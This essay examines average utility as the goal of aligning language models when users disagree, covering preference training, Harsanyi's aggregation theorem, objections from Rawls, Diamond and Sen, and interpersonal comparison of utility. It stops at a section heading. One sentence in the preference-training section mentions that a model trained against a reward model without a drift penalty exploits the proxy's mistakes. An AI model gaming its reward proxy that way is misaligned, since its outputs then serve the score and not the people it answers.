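# Average utility as the target of AI alignment when people's preferences conflict

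## What does it mean to align a model to average utility?

Aligning an AI model means getting it to behave as people want. People often want different things, so whoever trains the model needs a rule for combining their wishes. One rule is to pick the behaviour that gives people the highest average utility, where utility is a number for how good an outcome is for a person, or how strongly the person prefers it. The rule comes from utilitarian moral philosophy and from social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. Researchers now apply it to language models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, either as a goal or only as a way to evaluate them.

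Suppose someone types "I'm struggling with a loss" into a chatbot. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) use this message in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* to illustrate how users' preferences can conflict. Some users would want a reply that affirms their faith, while others would want a secular one about how healing takes time. The message doesn't show which kind of user wrote it. The model can give either reply, mix the two, or ask a question first. Each option settles the disagreement somehow and leaves some users with less than they hoped for.

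People disagree in this way even about ordinary requests. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and showed each of them 20 everyday prompts with four replies apiece. Three of the replies expressed different values (one traditional, one secular and one balanced, say), and the fourth was the default output of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. People split widely within every country, while the countries themselves looked much alike, so building one model per country would not resolve the disagreement. The size of the split does depend on which replies are offered. Americans picked the default reply 61% of the time and Indians 35%, and the main analysis excludes those choices. Including them shifts the results toward the values that the default reply tends to express, but a substantial share of people in each country still prefer something else.

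When 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all their answers fell in one corner of this range of values, which matched 41% of the human preference scores. The answers therefore already favored some people's values over others', whether or not anyone at the companies had chosen a rule for resolving the disagreement.

### Policies, utilities and the average

A policy is a model's rule for answering. It assigns a probability to every possible response to each prompt. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), Halpern, Micha and colleagues define a prompt so that it may include the whole conversation so far. A single policy can therefore answer a user who has mentioned her church differently from one who has mentioned his atheism, but it cannot tailor its answers to two users whose conversations are identical.

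Person i gets utility uᵢ(y) from response y. Their utility from a policy π, uᵢ(π), is the expected value of uᵢ(y), with each response weighted by its probability under π. For example, someone who gets utility 0.9 from the faith-affirming reply and 0.3 from the secular one gets 0.6 from a policy that gives each reply half the time.

A welfare function turns everyone's utilities into one score for the policy. The average is the simplest:

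W(π) = (1/n) Σ uᵢ(π)

Here n is the number of people in the population, and someone has to specify who that population includes. As long as the population stays fixed, maximising the average also maximises the sum. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, write the average as the expected utility of a randomly drawn user, with utilities between 0 and 1. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, use a more general version that gives each person a weight; equal weights give the plain average.

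A developer who cares only about W has no reason to let groups with conflicting preferences take turns. Suppose 60 of 100 users assign the secular reply a utility of 0.9 and the faith-affirming one 0.3, and the other 40 assign the reverse. Always giving the secular reply yields an average of 0.66, and always giving the faith-affirming one yields 0.54. Giving each reply in proportion to the users who prefer it, 60% and 40% of the time, yields about 0.61. The average of a mixture always lies between the averages of the policies it mixes, so mixing can't raise W above what the better policy achieves alone.

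The word "utility" has two meanings. For the utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham, it meant something like pleasure minus pain, a measure of how well a person's life goes. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1947 that if a person's preferences obey a few axioms, the person acts as if to maximise the expected value of a utility function. This function describes the person's preferences, not their happiness. The formula for W works with either meaning, but high average preference satisfaction is not the same as high average well-being. For example, a grieving user may strongly prefer a reply that encourages denial and be worse off for reading it.

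Most technical work on alignment uses the preference reading, but even people's preferences fit a utility function only loosely. Lambert points out in *Lecture 8* of a 2026 course on preference training that real preference data satisfy essentially none of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. People's preferences drift during labelling and depend on how the question is framed. On complicated matters, people may even prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The theory has to assume a stable utility function uᵢ for each person, which is an idealisation.

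### How preference training works

Nobody can observe uᵢ directly, so developers work from people's choices, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF is one part of the training that follows a model's initial training on text. As Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers also teach the model to follow instructions and train it on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. They use preferences for qualities that have no checkably right answer, such as the tone of a reply or the quality of a poem, and people can reasonably differ about these.

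The procedure starts from a model that can already follow instructions, called the reference model. It produces two or more responses to a prompt, and an annotator, a person who judges responses for training, picks the best one. Some interfaces also let the annotator rate how much better it is, as early versions of Claude did with an eight-point scale. According to Lambert, though, almost everyone reduces the judgement to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a comparison is simple but may hide how strong the preference is.

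To get from choices to numbers, developers assume the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. In the version that Gölz and colleagues apply to each user separately, person i picks response y over response z with probability

σ(β(uᵢ(y) − uᵢ(z))), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

The choice precision β measures how reliably people pick the response with the higher utility. When β = 5, a person who is indifferent picks either response half the time, a utility gap of 0.2 raises the better response's chance to about 73%, and a gap of 0.6 raises it to about 95%. We can therefore infer how strongly someone prefers a response from how consistently they choose it, but only if we can observe the same person choosing many times. In practice, an annotator may judge a given pair only once.

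Developers next fit a reward model, a function that gives each response a single score, so that differences between scores predict the annotators' choices. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this fitting as logistic regression on reward differences. The predictions depend only on these differences, so adding ten to every score would not change them. A score of 3 therefore does not mean three units of anyone's utility.

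Fitting a standard reward model pools all annotators' choices. If 90 annotators always prefer one response and 10 always prefer another, the model treats the data as coming from one person who picks the first response nine times out of ten. Gölz and colleagues call this imaginary person a "mythical user". The simplification does little harm when annotators differ only through slips of attention. When they really disagree, Halpern and colleagues argue, fitting the reward model is no longer just estimation but a way of aggregating preferences, with trade-offs that the training objective does not make explicit.

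In the last step, developers adjust the model to produce responses with high scores while keeping it close to the reference model. They maximise

(average reward) − λ × (distance from the reference model).

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and λ sets how heavily drift is penalised. The penalty is needed because the reward model is only a proxy, and a model trained to maximise its scores without a penalty ends up exploiting the proxy's mistakes. In the ideal case, the trained policy's probability for each response is the reference model's probability multiplied by e^(reward/λ), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the reference model gives response y 80% and response z 20%, and z scores one point higher. With λ = 0.5 the trained policy gives z about 65%, and with λ = 0.25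 about 93%, so small differences in reward can become large differences in behaviour. A response that the reference model would never produce still has zero probability after training, however much people would have liked it.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular shortcut, drops the separate reward model. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) shows how to express a response's reward in terms of how much more probable the trained policy makes it than the reference model does. Substituting this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula allows the policy to be trained directly on the comparisons. DPO still pools the annotators' comparisons as if they all came from one user.

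No one computes W during this process. Whether preference training still ends up near the policy with the highest average utility is a mathematical question, and the answer is not obvious from the procedure.

### Taste, values and beliefs

A record of which of two responses a person chose doesn't include their reason. People disagree for reasons that call for different treatment, but averaging their choices treats all disagreements the same way.

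Some disagreement is only about how people like their own questions answered. Lambert gives the example of a user who panics about a presentation the next day. One reply bluntly tells the user to practise, sleep and stop overthinking it, while a warmer one acknowledges the stress and then suggests a single practice run. No one else has much reason to mind which reply this user gets. If the model could learn each user's taste, it could give everyone the version they prefer. The remaining conflict would be over how to answer users whose tastes it hasn't learned yet, and averaging over tastes is one way to choose that default.

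Disagreement about values concerns how the model treats everyone. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), a philosophical critique of preference-based alignment, describes a hypothetical in which most users say they would personally enjoy a model that can write out copyrighted short stories. If the same people were asked what such a model ought to do, all things considered, some might well answer differently, because authors have a stake in it too. Personalisation does not help an author who objects, because a private copy of the model that declines to reproduce her stories does not change the copies other people use. In other applications, such as kidney allocation, which is one of the cases Wojtowicz and colleagues study, a resource that goes to one person cannot go to another.

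Preferences can also conflict because people's beliefs differ. Two parents who both want healthy children may want opposite answers about whether organic food is healthier than genetically modified food, because they disagree about the evidence. Zhang and colleagues print sample answers from models they trained, including one that calls the superiority of organic food a myth and another that says more research is needed. One parent may be mistaken, and a model that gives the more popular answer could score well on average preference while misinforming most of the people who asked.

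The categories overlap. Someone who wants a faith-affirming reply to grief may have a taste for that kind of comfort, believe that the dead live on, or think that a public chatbot should show respect for religion. The data usually doesn't show which. Zhang and colleagues did ask annotators to explain their choices in the preference dataset they built, and have explanations for 44% of its comparisons. Annotators' choices also may not reflect what they themselves want. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* stresses that companies typically ask annotators which response better meets a standard such as helpfulness or harmlessness, so their answers are judgements about the response more than reports of their own utility.

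### A population of 90 and 10

A small example shows what the average does and how it differs from other rules. A chatbot has 100 users, 90 of whom want one style of behaviour and 10 another. Its developer can choose among three policies. Policy A answers everyone in the way the majority prefers. Policy B mostly does the same, but makes real allowances for the minority. Policy C gives only answers that both groups find equally acceptable.

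We assume for now that the utilities are comparable, so that 0.6 for a minority user is exactly as good as 0.6 for a majority user. This is a strong assumption, and the example depends on it.

| Policy | Utility of each of the 90 majority users | Utility of each of the 10 minority users | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.82 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.78 |
| C | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

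The average for A is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and the same method gives the other two averages. A developer who maximises average utility picks A.

### How the average entered alignment research

The idea came to alignment research from welfare economics. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that, under certain conditions of rationality and unanimity, a collective ranking must follow a weighted sum of individual utilities. Some of the first alignment papers to take up the theorem did so mainly to show where it does not apply. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) finds that a fixed weighted sum is appropriate for a machine acting for several people only when those people share the same beliefs. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017), which asks whose values a powerful decision-making machine should serve, reaches a similar conclusion.

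*Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) objects that maximising the satisfaction of preferences ignores how that satisfaction is distributed, and is more favourable to reaching shared principles through voting and discussion. By 2024 RLHF was widely used and aggregation had become a practical problem. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) urged developers to borrow from the theory of voting. One obstacle in that theory is Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, which rules out any fully satisfactory way of combining people's rankings. The theorem does not apply to an average of utilities, because the average uses not only rankings but also how much each person prefers one option to another, measured on a scale that is the same for everybody.

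Gölz and colleagues (2025) call satisfying users on average a "minimal requirement" for a model that serves people with diverse preferences, but do not argue that it is the right final goal. They ask whether current training methods meet this requirement by comparing the average utility a method achieves with the best average available. This seems a fair test of methods designed with a single user in mind. But the requirement is more demanding than "minimal" suggests. A developer who deliberately picked policy C to treat both groups alike would get an average of 0.65 where 0.82 was possible, and the difference would count as a shortfall.

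Wojtowicz and colleagues leave more room for such a choice. They too start from a weighted sum of utilities, citing Harsanyi, but they let the developer limit how much harm a policy may do to any person or group. They then look for the policy with the highest sum within those limits.

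## Why should the average be the target?

Philosophers long defended utilitarianism without explaining why anyone should add people's utilities together. Bentham told his readers to sum everyone's gains and losses, but gave no argument for summing. Mill, Sidgwick and Hare argued for other parts of the doctrine and took summing for granted, as Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) point out in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*. Harsanyi published two arguments for summing, in 1953 and 1955.

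Both arguments use the theory of choice under risk that von Neumann and Morgenstern had recently developed. Few economists at the time applied this theory to social welfare. Arrow, for example, had proved his impossibility theorem for options that involved no uncertainty, and Mongin and Pivato (2016) portray Harsanyi as going against the prevailing approach.

### An equal chance of being anyone

In *Cardinal Utility in Welfare Economics and in the Theory of Risk-taking*, Harsanyi (1953) looked for a way to separate moral judgements about society from self-interested ones. Someone who supports a policy because she benefits from it is only expressing self-interest. To judge impartially, she should ask which policy she would choose if she had an equal chance of being anyone in the society.

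Suppose this observer is rational in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense, so that she maximises expected utility. With n people, she has a probability of 1/n of being each of them, and a policy π is worth

(1/n)u₁(π) + (1/n)u₂(π) + … + (1/n)uₙ(π)

to her. This is the average utility W(π). Harsanyi's 1955 paper, in a passage that the online essay *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism* quotes, describes the result as the "arithmetical mean of the utilities of all individuals in the society".

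In the example of the chatbot with 100 users, the observer has a 90% chance of being a majority user and a 10% chance of being a minority user. Her expected utility is 0.82 under policy A, 0.78 under B and 0.65 under C, so she picks A. Gölz and colleagues define average utility as the expected utility of a randomly drawn user, which describes the same lottery.

The observer has to imagine having the other person's tastes as well as their circumstances. An atheist who pictures herself as a grieving believer must rank the replies, and gambles among them, as the believer would. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk call this the Principle of Acceptance. Harsanyi mentioned it only in a footnote in 1955 and stated it precisely in 1977. The principle doesn't determine whether the believer's best reply is as good as the atheist's best reply. The observer has to place both on a single scale of her own, and two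 observers who do this differently will give the same people different weights.

John Rawls made the best-known objection. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he also asked what people would choose without knowing who they were going to be, behind what he called a "veil of ignorance", but he did not let them use probabilities. He argued that they have no evidence about who they will be, so the figure of 1/n rests only on the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities are equally likely when nothing favours one over another. Rawls thought this too weak a basis for a decision that would settle the course of a person's life. He concluded that they should choose the option whose worst outcome is best, a rule called maximin, at least if they care little about gains above a secure minimum and the other options could turn out to be intolerable.

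Harsanyi answered in 1975 that the observer gives everyone the same probability because an impartial judge gives everyone's interests the same weight. The probability isn't an estimate, since nobody is really in doubt about who they are. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk side with Harsanyi, and for a chatbot the reply seems right, since a developer can count the users and could draw one at random. Harsanyi also thought maximin was absurd as a general rule for decisions. Someone in New York who followed it would turn down an excellent job in Chicago and keep a dreary one at home, because the plane might crash. Rawls replied that he meant the rule for the basic institutions of a society, not for small choices like this one. By that standard, it wouldn't apply to most chatbot replies either.

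Rawls also complained that utilitarians overlook the distinction between persons, and this is harder to answer. An observer who takes a 10% risk of getting 0.1 has a 90% chance of getting 0.9 in return. The ten minority users under policy A get 0.1 and nothing in return, because the people who get 0.9 are other people. Harsanyi's observer argument doesn't really answer this complaint, since it starts by treating a choice between people as one person's gamble.

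### The aggregation theorem

The argument in Harsanyi (1955), *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, starts from how individuals and society rank lotteries and does not require an imaginary observer. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. A language model's policy is a lottery because it assigns a probability to each possible response.

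Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory rests on four axioms about such rankings. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk state them roughly as follows:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, one is at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if lottery X is no worse than Y, and Y is no worse than Z, then X is no worse than Z.
- Independence: if one lottery is better than another, it stays better when both are mixed with the same chance of some third lottery.
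- Continuity: if one lottery is better than a second and the second is better than a third, then some mixtures of the best and worst are better than the middle one, and other mixtures are worse.

Anyone whose ranking satisfies these axioms ranks lotteries by expected utility, and the axioms also let us measure the utilities. We can assign a utility of 1 to a person's favourite reply and 0 to her least favourite. If she is indifferent between getting a balanced reply for certain and a lottery with a 60% chance of her favourite and a 40% chance of her least favourite, the balanced reply has a utility of 0.6. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, but once it is made, her preferences among lotteries determine every other utility.

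Harsanyi assumed that each individual's ranking satisfies the axioms, and that society's ranking does too. He added Pareto indifference: if every individual is indifferent between two lotteries, so is society. From these assumptions he proved that social utility must be

a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + b,

where the a's are fixed weights and b is a constant that makes no difference to the ranking.

The proof represents each lottery as a list of probabilities. When one lottery replaces another, a person's gain in expected utility is found by multiplying the change in each outcome's probability by the person's utility for that outcome, then adding the results. The gain is therefore a linear function of the changes in probability, and so is society's gain. According to Pareto indifference, society's gain is zero whenever every individual's gain is zero. By a standard result in linear algebra, a linear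 function that is zero wherever several others are all zero must be a weighted sum of those others. Society's gain is therefore a weighted sum of the individual gains.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give a more intuitive version, which also shows where the ethical assumption does its work. Suppose a coin toss decides whether each of two users gets a good or a bad reply. In one lottery, heads gives both users the good reply and tails gives both the bad one. In another, heads gives the good reply to the first user only, and tails gives it to the second user only. Each user has a 50% chance of a good reply in both lotteries, so both users are indifferent and society must be too. Write S(1,0) for society's utility when only the first user gets a good reply, and so on. Then

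S(1,1) + S(0,0) = S(1,0) + S(0,1).

Rearranging gives S(1,1) − S(0,1) = S(1,0) − S(0,0). A good reply for the first user adds the same amount of social utility whether or not the second user gets one, which is what it means for social utility to be a sum.

Someone who cares about equality may object to the coin toss step. The first lottery always leaves the two users equally well off and the second never does, yet Pareto indifference rules out preferring either one before the argument has reached a conclusion about inequality. Greaves (2017), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, therefore counts a belief in the intrinsic value of equality as a principled reason to reject Pareto conditions on lotteries. Someone who rejects them can still accept Pareto conditions on outcomes that are certain. The theorem also assumes that everyone agrees about the probabilities,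 and it fails when their beliefs differ.

### Positive weights and equal weights

The theorem as Harsanyi first proved it doesn't guarantee that anyone's utility counts in their favour. A society that ranked lotteries by the negative of one person's utility would still satisfy Pareto indifference. We can rule this out by also requiring society to rank one lottery above another whenever the first is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. Every individual's weight can then be taken as positive. Harsanyi suggested this addition in a footnote to the 1955 paper.

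Requiring positive weights does not determine which policy is best. In the chatbot example, the 90 majority users all have the same utilities, as do the 10 minority users, so only the total weight on each group matters. Let m be the majority's share of the total weight. Social utility is then 0.1 + 0.8m for policy A, 0.6 + 0.2m for policy B, and 0.65 for policy C. A is best if m is above about 0.83, C is best if m is below 0.25, and B is best in between. Weighting the 100 users equally gives m = 0.9 and selects A, while weighting the two groups equally gives m = 0.5 and selects B. The theorem is compatible with all three policies, so the choice of A depends entirely on counting each person equally.

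So equal weights need an argument of their own. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk add a Principle of Impartiality, according to which two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. Suppose one outcome puts Ann at level w and Bob at level v, and another swaps them. If the two are equally good, then

u_Ann(w) + u_Bob(v) = u_Ann(v) + u_Bob(w).

This holds at every pair of levels only if Ann's and Bob's utility functions differ by at most a constant. The constant doesn't affect any comparison between outcomes, so society can use the same function for both and add their utilities.

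This principle only makes sense if we can already tell when Ann and Bob are equally well off, and the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms don't help with that. Multiplying all of Ann's utilities by ten doesn't change her choices, and it doesn't change society's ranking either if we divide her weight by ten. "Equal weights" therefore has no meaning until we fix each person's scale. For this reason, the economist John Weymark describes Harsanyi's results as axiomatisations of "weighted utilitarian" rules in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism* (1991). Greaves, who defends Harsanyi on other points, accepts this criticism.

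Later mathematical work made the extra step explicit. Harsanyi's original theorem takes one fixed set of individual utilities, so it doesn't determine how society would rank the options if two people's utilities were swapped. Mongin (1994) proved a version in which the utilities can vary, and argued that it answers at least one major objection to Harsanyi's theorem. d'Aspremont and Mongin (2008), in *A welfarist version of Harsanyi's aggregation theorem*, stay closer to the original by keeping people's preferences fixed and varying only the utility functions that represent them. If they add anonymity, the condition that it doesn't matter which person has which utilities, the formula gives everyone's utility the same weight.

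### Diamond's coin

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond published a short comment on Harsanyi's paper. Suppose two people, Ann and Bob, have equally strong claims to something only one of them can have, so giving it to Ann is as good as giving it to Bob. The independence axiom then implies that tossing a coin between them is no better than just giving it to Ann. But tossing a coin seems fairer, because it gives Bob a chance. Diamond concluded that society's ranking need not satisfy independence, even if each individual's does.

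Suppose half of a chatbot's users assign a utility of 0.9 to a secular reply to a message about grief and 0.3 to a faith-affirming one, and the other half assign the reverse. Always giving the secular reply yields an average of 0.6. Giving each reply half the time yields the same average, but every user has an expected utility of 0.6, instead of half having 0.9 and half 0.3. Most people would probably see a reason to prefer the mixture, but a developer who maximises the average has none.

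The case for mixing is even stronger here than in Diamond's example, where Bob gets a chance at something but may still end up with nothing. Someone who sends the chatbot hundreds of messages will receive about half of the replies in the style they want, so the mixture evens out what people get over time as well as their chances. A user who asks about a loss only once benefits less from this.

Harsanyi was not persuaded. In the title of a 1975 article, he asked whether welfare economists have "a special exemption from Bayesian rationality". If independence is a requirement of rational choice, he saw no reason to relax it for choices made on behalf of other people. Defenders of independence can also point to a practical problem. Suppose the coin favours Ann. Society considered simply giving her the good worse than tossing a coin, so it ought to keep tossing instead of giving it to her.

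Diamond's supporters can reply that Bob has had his chance, and a second toss would be unfair to Ann. But this reply depends on counting "Ann gets it after a fair toss" and "Ann gets it without one" as different outcomes. The philosopher John Broome argues that we should count them as different, and that the case then doesn't violate independence. In his view, tossing the coin is better because it leads to better outcomes, in which nobody has been treated unfairly. The risk is that any violation of the axioms could be explained away by describing the outcomes more finely, so the axioms would rule nothing out. Broome therefore allows two outcomes to count as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other.

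If Broome is right, the developer still has to decide whether the unfairness is bad for Bob. If it is, it lowers his utility, and the sum in Harsanyi's theorem can take account of it. But an annotator who compares two replies would never report this loss, because it depends on how the model treats everyone across many conversations. If the unfairness is instead bad without being bad for anyone, two policies could be equally good for every individual and still differ in value, contrary to Pareto indifference. In both cases, an average that developers compute from ratings of single replies leaves out the unfairness.

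### Does the theorem support utilitarianism?

The economist Amartya Sen accepted Harsanyi's mathematics but denied that it had much to do with utilitarianism. Utilitarians want to add up well-being, whereas Harsanyi's theorem adds up von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, which describe how a person ranks lotteries. These utilities put outcomes in the same order as the person's well-being does, but equal differences in utility need not be equal differences in well-being.

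Suppose each person's von Neumann–Morgenstern utility is the square root of their well-being. They are then cautious about risk, preferring 5 units of well-being for certain to an even chance of 10 or nothing. A society in which two people have 5 units each has the same total well-being as one in which one person has 10 and the other has none. But the sum of the square roots is about 4.5 in the equal society and 3.2 in the unequal one, so Harsanyi's formula ranks the equal society higher. Such a rule is prioritarian, meaning it gives more weight to gains for people who are worse off.

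What a chatbot should do can depend on how the utilities are spaced. Suppose the numbers given for policies A, B and C measure well-being, and all users have the same attitude to risk. If their utilities are the square roots of those numbers, A averages slightly more than B, 0.885 to 0.882. If users are more cautious and their utilities are the cube roots, B averages more than A, 0.920 to 0.915. Under the theorem, a developer should average these transformed numbers. The theorem doesn't support averaging the well-being figures themselves, which would put A ahead by a clear margin.

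Gustafsson and Kowalczyk think that Sen is right about this, but that the theorem is still important because it ties a society's attitude to inequality to individuals' attitude to risk. To derive utilitarianism from it, Harsanyi would need what Broome calls Bernoulli's Hypothesis, the claim that a lottery is better for a person exactly when it gives her more expected well-being. This looks implausible at first, since it makes an even chance of doubling or losing all one's well-being just as good as keeping what one has. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk defend it indirectly. Given impartiality, the theorem implies that everyone must have the same attitude to risk, and risk neutrality seems the least arbitrary attitude for everyone to share. But it is hard to believe that everyone must have the same attitude to risk, and a sceptic could take this as a reason to reject one of the premises.

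Harsanyi never seems to have seen the force of Sen's objection. Sen wrote that there was "no obligation" to use von Neumann–Morgenstern values whenever one talked about welfare. Harsanyi replied that Sen was proposing to act as a utilitarian while using different words, which he called a "rather elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". Fleurbaey and Mongin (2016) report that the economists who read this exchange mostly kept their existing views. Those who disliked utilitarianism endorsed Sen's critique without examining it further, and those who used utilitarian methods made little effort to answer it.

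Greaves defends Harsanyi by questioning whether "well-being" had a precise enough meaning for the two to disagree about. Suppose someone has cubic packages and asks whether one that is "twice as big" needs a door twice as wide. The answer depends on whether "twice as big" refers to the side, the face or the volume, although everyone can tell which of two packages is bigger. Greaves tentatively suggests that earlier utilitarians used "well-being" in a similar way. They could say that one life was better than another, but their usage didn't settle how much better. If so, Harsanyi was free to make the word precise by tying it to choices among lotteries, and with that definition a weighted form of utilitarianism follows from his premises.

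Her defence depends on the word not already referring to some other measure of well-being. She considers a few candidates, such as counting the smallest differences in happiness a person can have, or identifying a physical quantity in the brain that happiness consists of, and finds them either doubtful or so far unavailable. Ng (1999) argues instead that the two kinds of utility are the same apart from where the zero lies. Weymark was not persuaded by this general kind of response. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005), he grants that Broome and the philosopher Mathias Risse had found a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he does not think it is enough to vindicate Harsanyi's ethical conclusion.

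For a developer who accepts Harsanyi's premises, this dispute is largely about what to call the result. The premises lead to a weighted sum of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, whether or not anyone describes it as a sum of well-being. But the developer can't assume that the theorem still applies if they measure something other than those utilities.

### Utilities from noisy choices

Alignment researchers who cite Harsanyi do measure something else. In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) propose a way to learn average utility from pooled comparisons, and they justify that target with Harsanyi's 1955 theorem. They list the theorem's conditions, including that society treat users symmetrically, and conclude that "utilitarian aggregation is justified under widely accepted axioms". Wojtowicz and colleagues also cite the theorem, but only to justify restricting attention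 to weighted sums. They leave the weights open, which is closer to what Harsanyi proved.

Both papers define utility through the Bradley–Terry model, in which people choose between two fixed responses and never between lotteries. Aouad and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their utilities are over "deterministic outcomes, rather than stochastic prospects", but they do not discuss the implications.

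Suppose half of the users want a faith-affirming reply to a message about grief, the other half want a secular one, and a balanced reply is everyone's second choice. Each user picks their favourite over the balanced reply 86% of the time, and the balanced reply over their least favourite 77% of the time. In the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1, these rates correspond to utility gaps of 1.8 and 1.2. If we rescale utilities so that each user's favourite gets 1 and their least favourite gets 0, the balanced reply gets 0.4. Always giving the secular reply has a higher average utility of 0.5, because half of the users get 1 and the other half get 0.

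Now suppose we ask the same users about lotteries. Each would choose the balanced reply for certain over a gamble unless the gamble offered more than a 60% chance of their favourite. The balanced reply then has a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility of 0.6 and beats the secular one. These answers are consistent with the users' earlier comparisons, because how reliably a person chooses one reply over another doesn't determine their attitude to gambling between them. Harsanyi's theorem applies to the utility of 0.6, but a model fitted to the comparisons would learn 0.4.

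Reliable choices also may not reveal strong preferences, because how consistently someone chooses depends on how easy the comparison is as well as how much they care about the outcome. If two replies were identical except for a spelling mistake in one, almost every annotator would pick the clean version. The Bradley–Terry model would then infer a large difference in utility, though most people would barely care which one they received. With two long replies that have different strengths, the same annotator might pick each about half the time just because they are hard to compare.

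Leaving lotteries out of the argument doesn't avoid the problem, because the training objective involves them. Aouad and colleagues, like most of the field, value a policy by the expected utility of its responses. This treats the policy as a lottery and assumes that each person ranks such lotteries by the expected value of the utilities inferred from their choices. Someone whose ranking satisfies the axioms has only one utility function whose expected value matches that ranking, apart from the choice of zero and unit, and the Bradley–Terry model is not guaranteed to find it.

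The objective also includes the penalty for drifting away from the reference model, so it no longer satisfies the independence axiom. If two different policies get the same score, a mixture of them gets a higher one. Developers don't mean the penalty as a view about what is good for society, but Harsanyi's theorem still doesn't apply to the ranking of policies that training follows.

In 1952 the economist Marcus Fleming developed another argument for adding utilities, one that doesn't use lotteries, and Harsanyi later endorsed it. It requires at least three people and a principle of separability: if two outcomes differ only in how they affect two people, then which outcome is better doesn't depend on how well off everyone else is. Together with some technical conditions, this is enough to build utility scales whose sum ranks outcomes correctly. These utilities come from judgements about when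 a gain for one person is morally equal to a gain for another, and annotators who compare two replies don't make such judgements either.

A more direct remedy would be to ask people about lotteries. An annotator could choose between a model that always gives a balanced reply to a certain kind of question and one that gives her favorite reply 60% of the time and her least favorite the rest of the time. With enough of these choices, researchers could measure the utilities in Harsanyi's theorem, if people answered consistently. In their own experiment, Aouad and colleagues instead asked a language model to play 200 people, based on survey answers from real individuals. They fitted utilities to the probability that each simulated person would prefer one reply to another, and treated those utilities as the truth.

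## Can one person's utility be compared with another's?

We can multiply all of someone's utilities by ten, or add three to each, without changing the preferences they describe. An average of different people's utilities is therefore meaningless, like the average of one person's height in inches and another's in centimetres.

Adding a constant to a user's utilities doesn't change which policy is best, because it changes the average for every policy by the same amount. Multiplying a user's utilities by a positive number can change which policy is best, even though the user's preferences stay the same. In the example of the chatbot with 90 majority and 10 minority users, doubling each minority user's utilities makes policy A worth 0.2 to each of them, B 1.2 and C 1.3. The averages become 0.83 for A, 0.84 for B and 0.715 for C, so the best policy is B instead of A. Any multiplier above 1.8 puts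 B ahead of A, and above 27 the best policy is C.

The British economist Lionel Robbins argued in his *Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932) that no observation could show which multiplier is right. He was disputing the claim that moving money from rich to poor must raise total utility, because an extra pound means less to someone who already has many. That claim assumes that rich and poor people get similar satisfaction from the same income, and Robbins thought economists had no scientific evidence for this. In a 1938 comment, reprinted as *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1997), he recalled a story about a Brahmin who rejected Bentham's doctrine because he considered himself ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins did not sympathize with the Brahmin but saw no way to prove him wrong.

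He thought equal treatment rests on ethics, not measurement, and didn't conclude that governments should favour Brahmins. Mises Wire quotes him describing his politics as "provisional utilitarianism" and calling political calculations that fail to treat people as equals "morally revolting" in most cases. Most economists took the more sceptical lesson that we have no access to other people's minds, according to *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, an essay on utilitarianism.net that argues against this view.

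### Rankings alone

Without comparisons between people, economists mostly worked with each person's ranking of the options. In 1951 Arrow studied rules that use only these rankings and turn any combination of them into a complete and transitive collective ranking. He required that if everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking does too. He also required that the collective ranking of two options depend only on how people rank those two, a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives. He proved that with three or more options, the only rules that meet these conditions are dictatorships, in which one person's strict preferences always prevail.

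Majority voting shows what goes wrong. Suppose three equally large groups of users rank three replies to a message about grief:

- The first group prefers the secular reply to the balanced one, and the balanced one to the faith-affirming one.
- The second prefers the balanced reply to the faith-affirming one, and the faith-affirming one to the secular one.
- The third prefers the faith-affirming reply to the secular one, and finds the balanced one evasive and worst of all.

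Two groups out of three prefer secular to balanced, two prefer balanced to faith-affirming, and two prefer faith-affirming to secular, so the majority preference is circular. We could break the circle if we knew that one group hardly cared, but rankings don't contain that information. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, argue that the most promising escape from Arrow's theorem is to allow richer information about people's well-being.

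### What each kind of comparison allows

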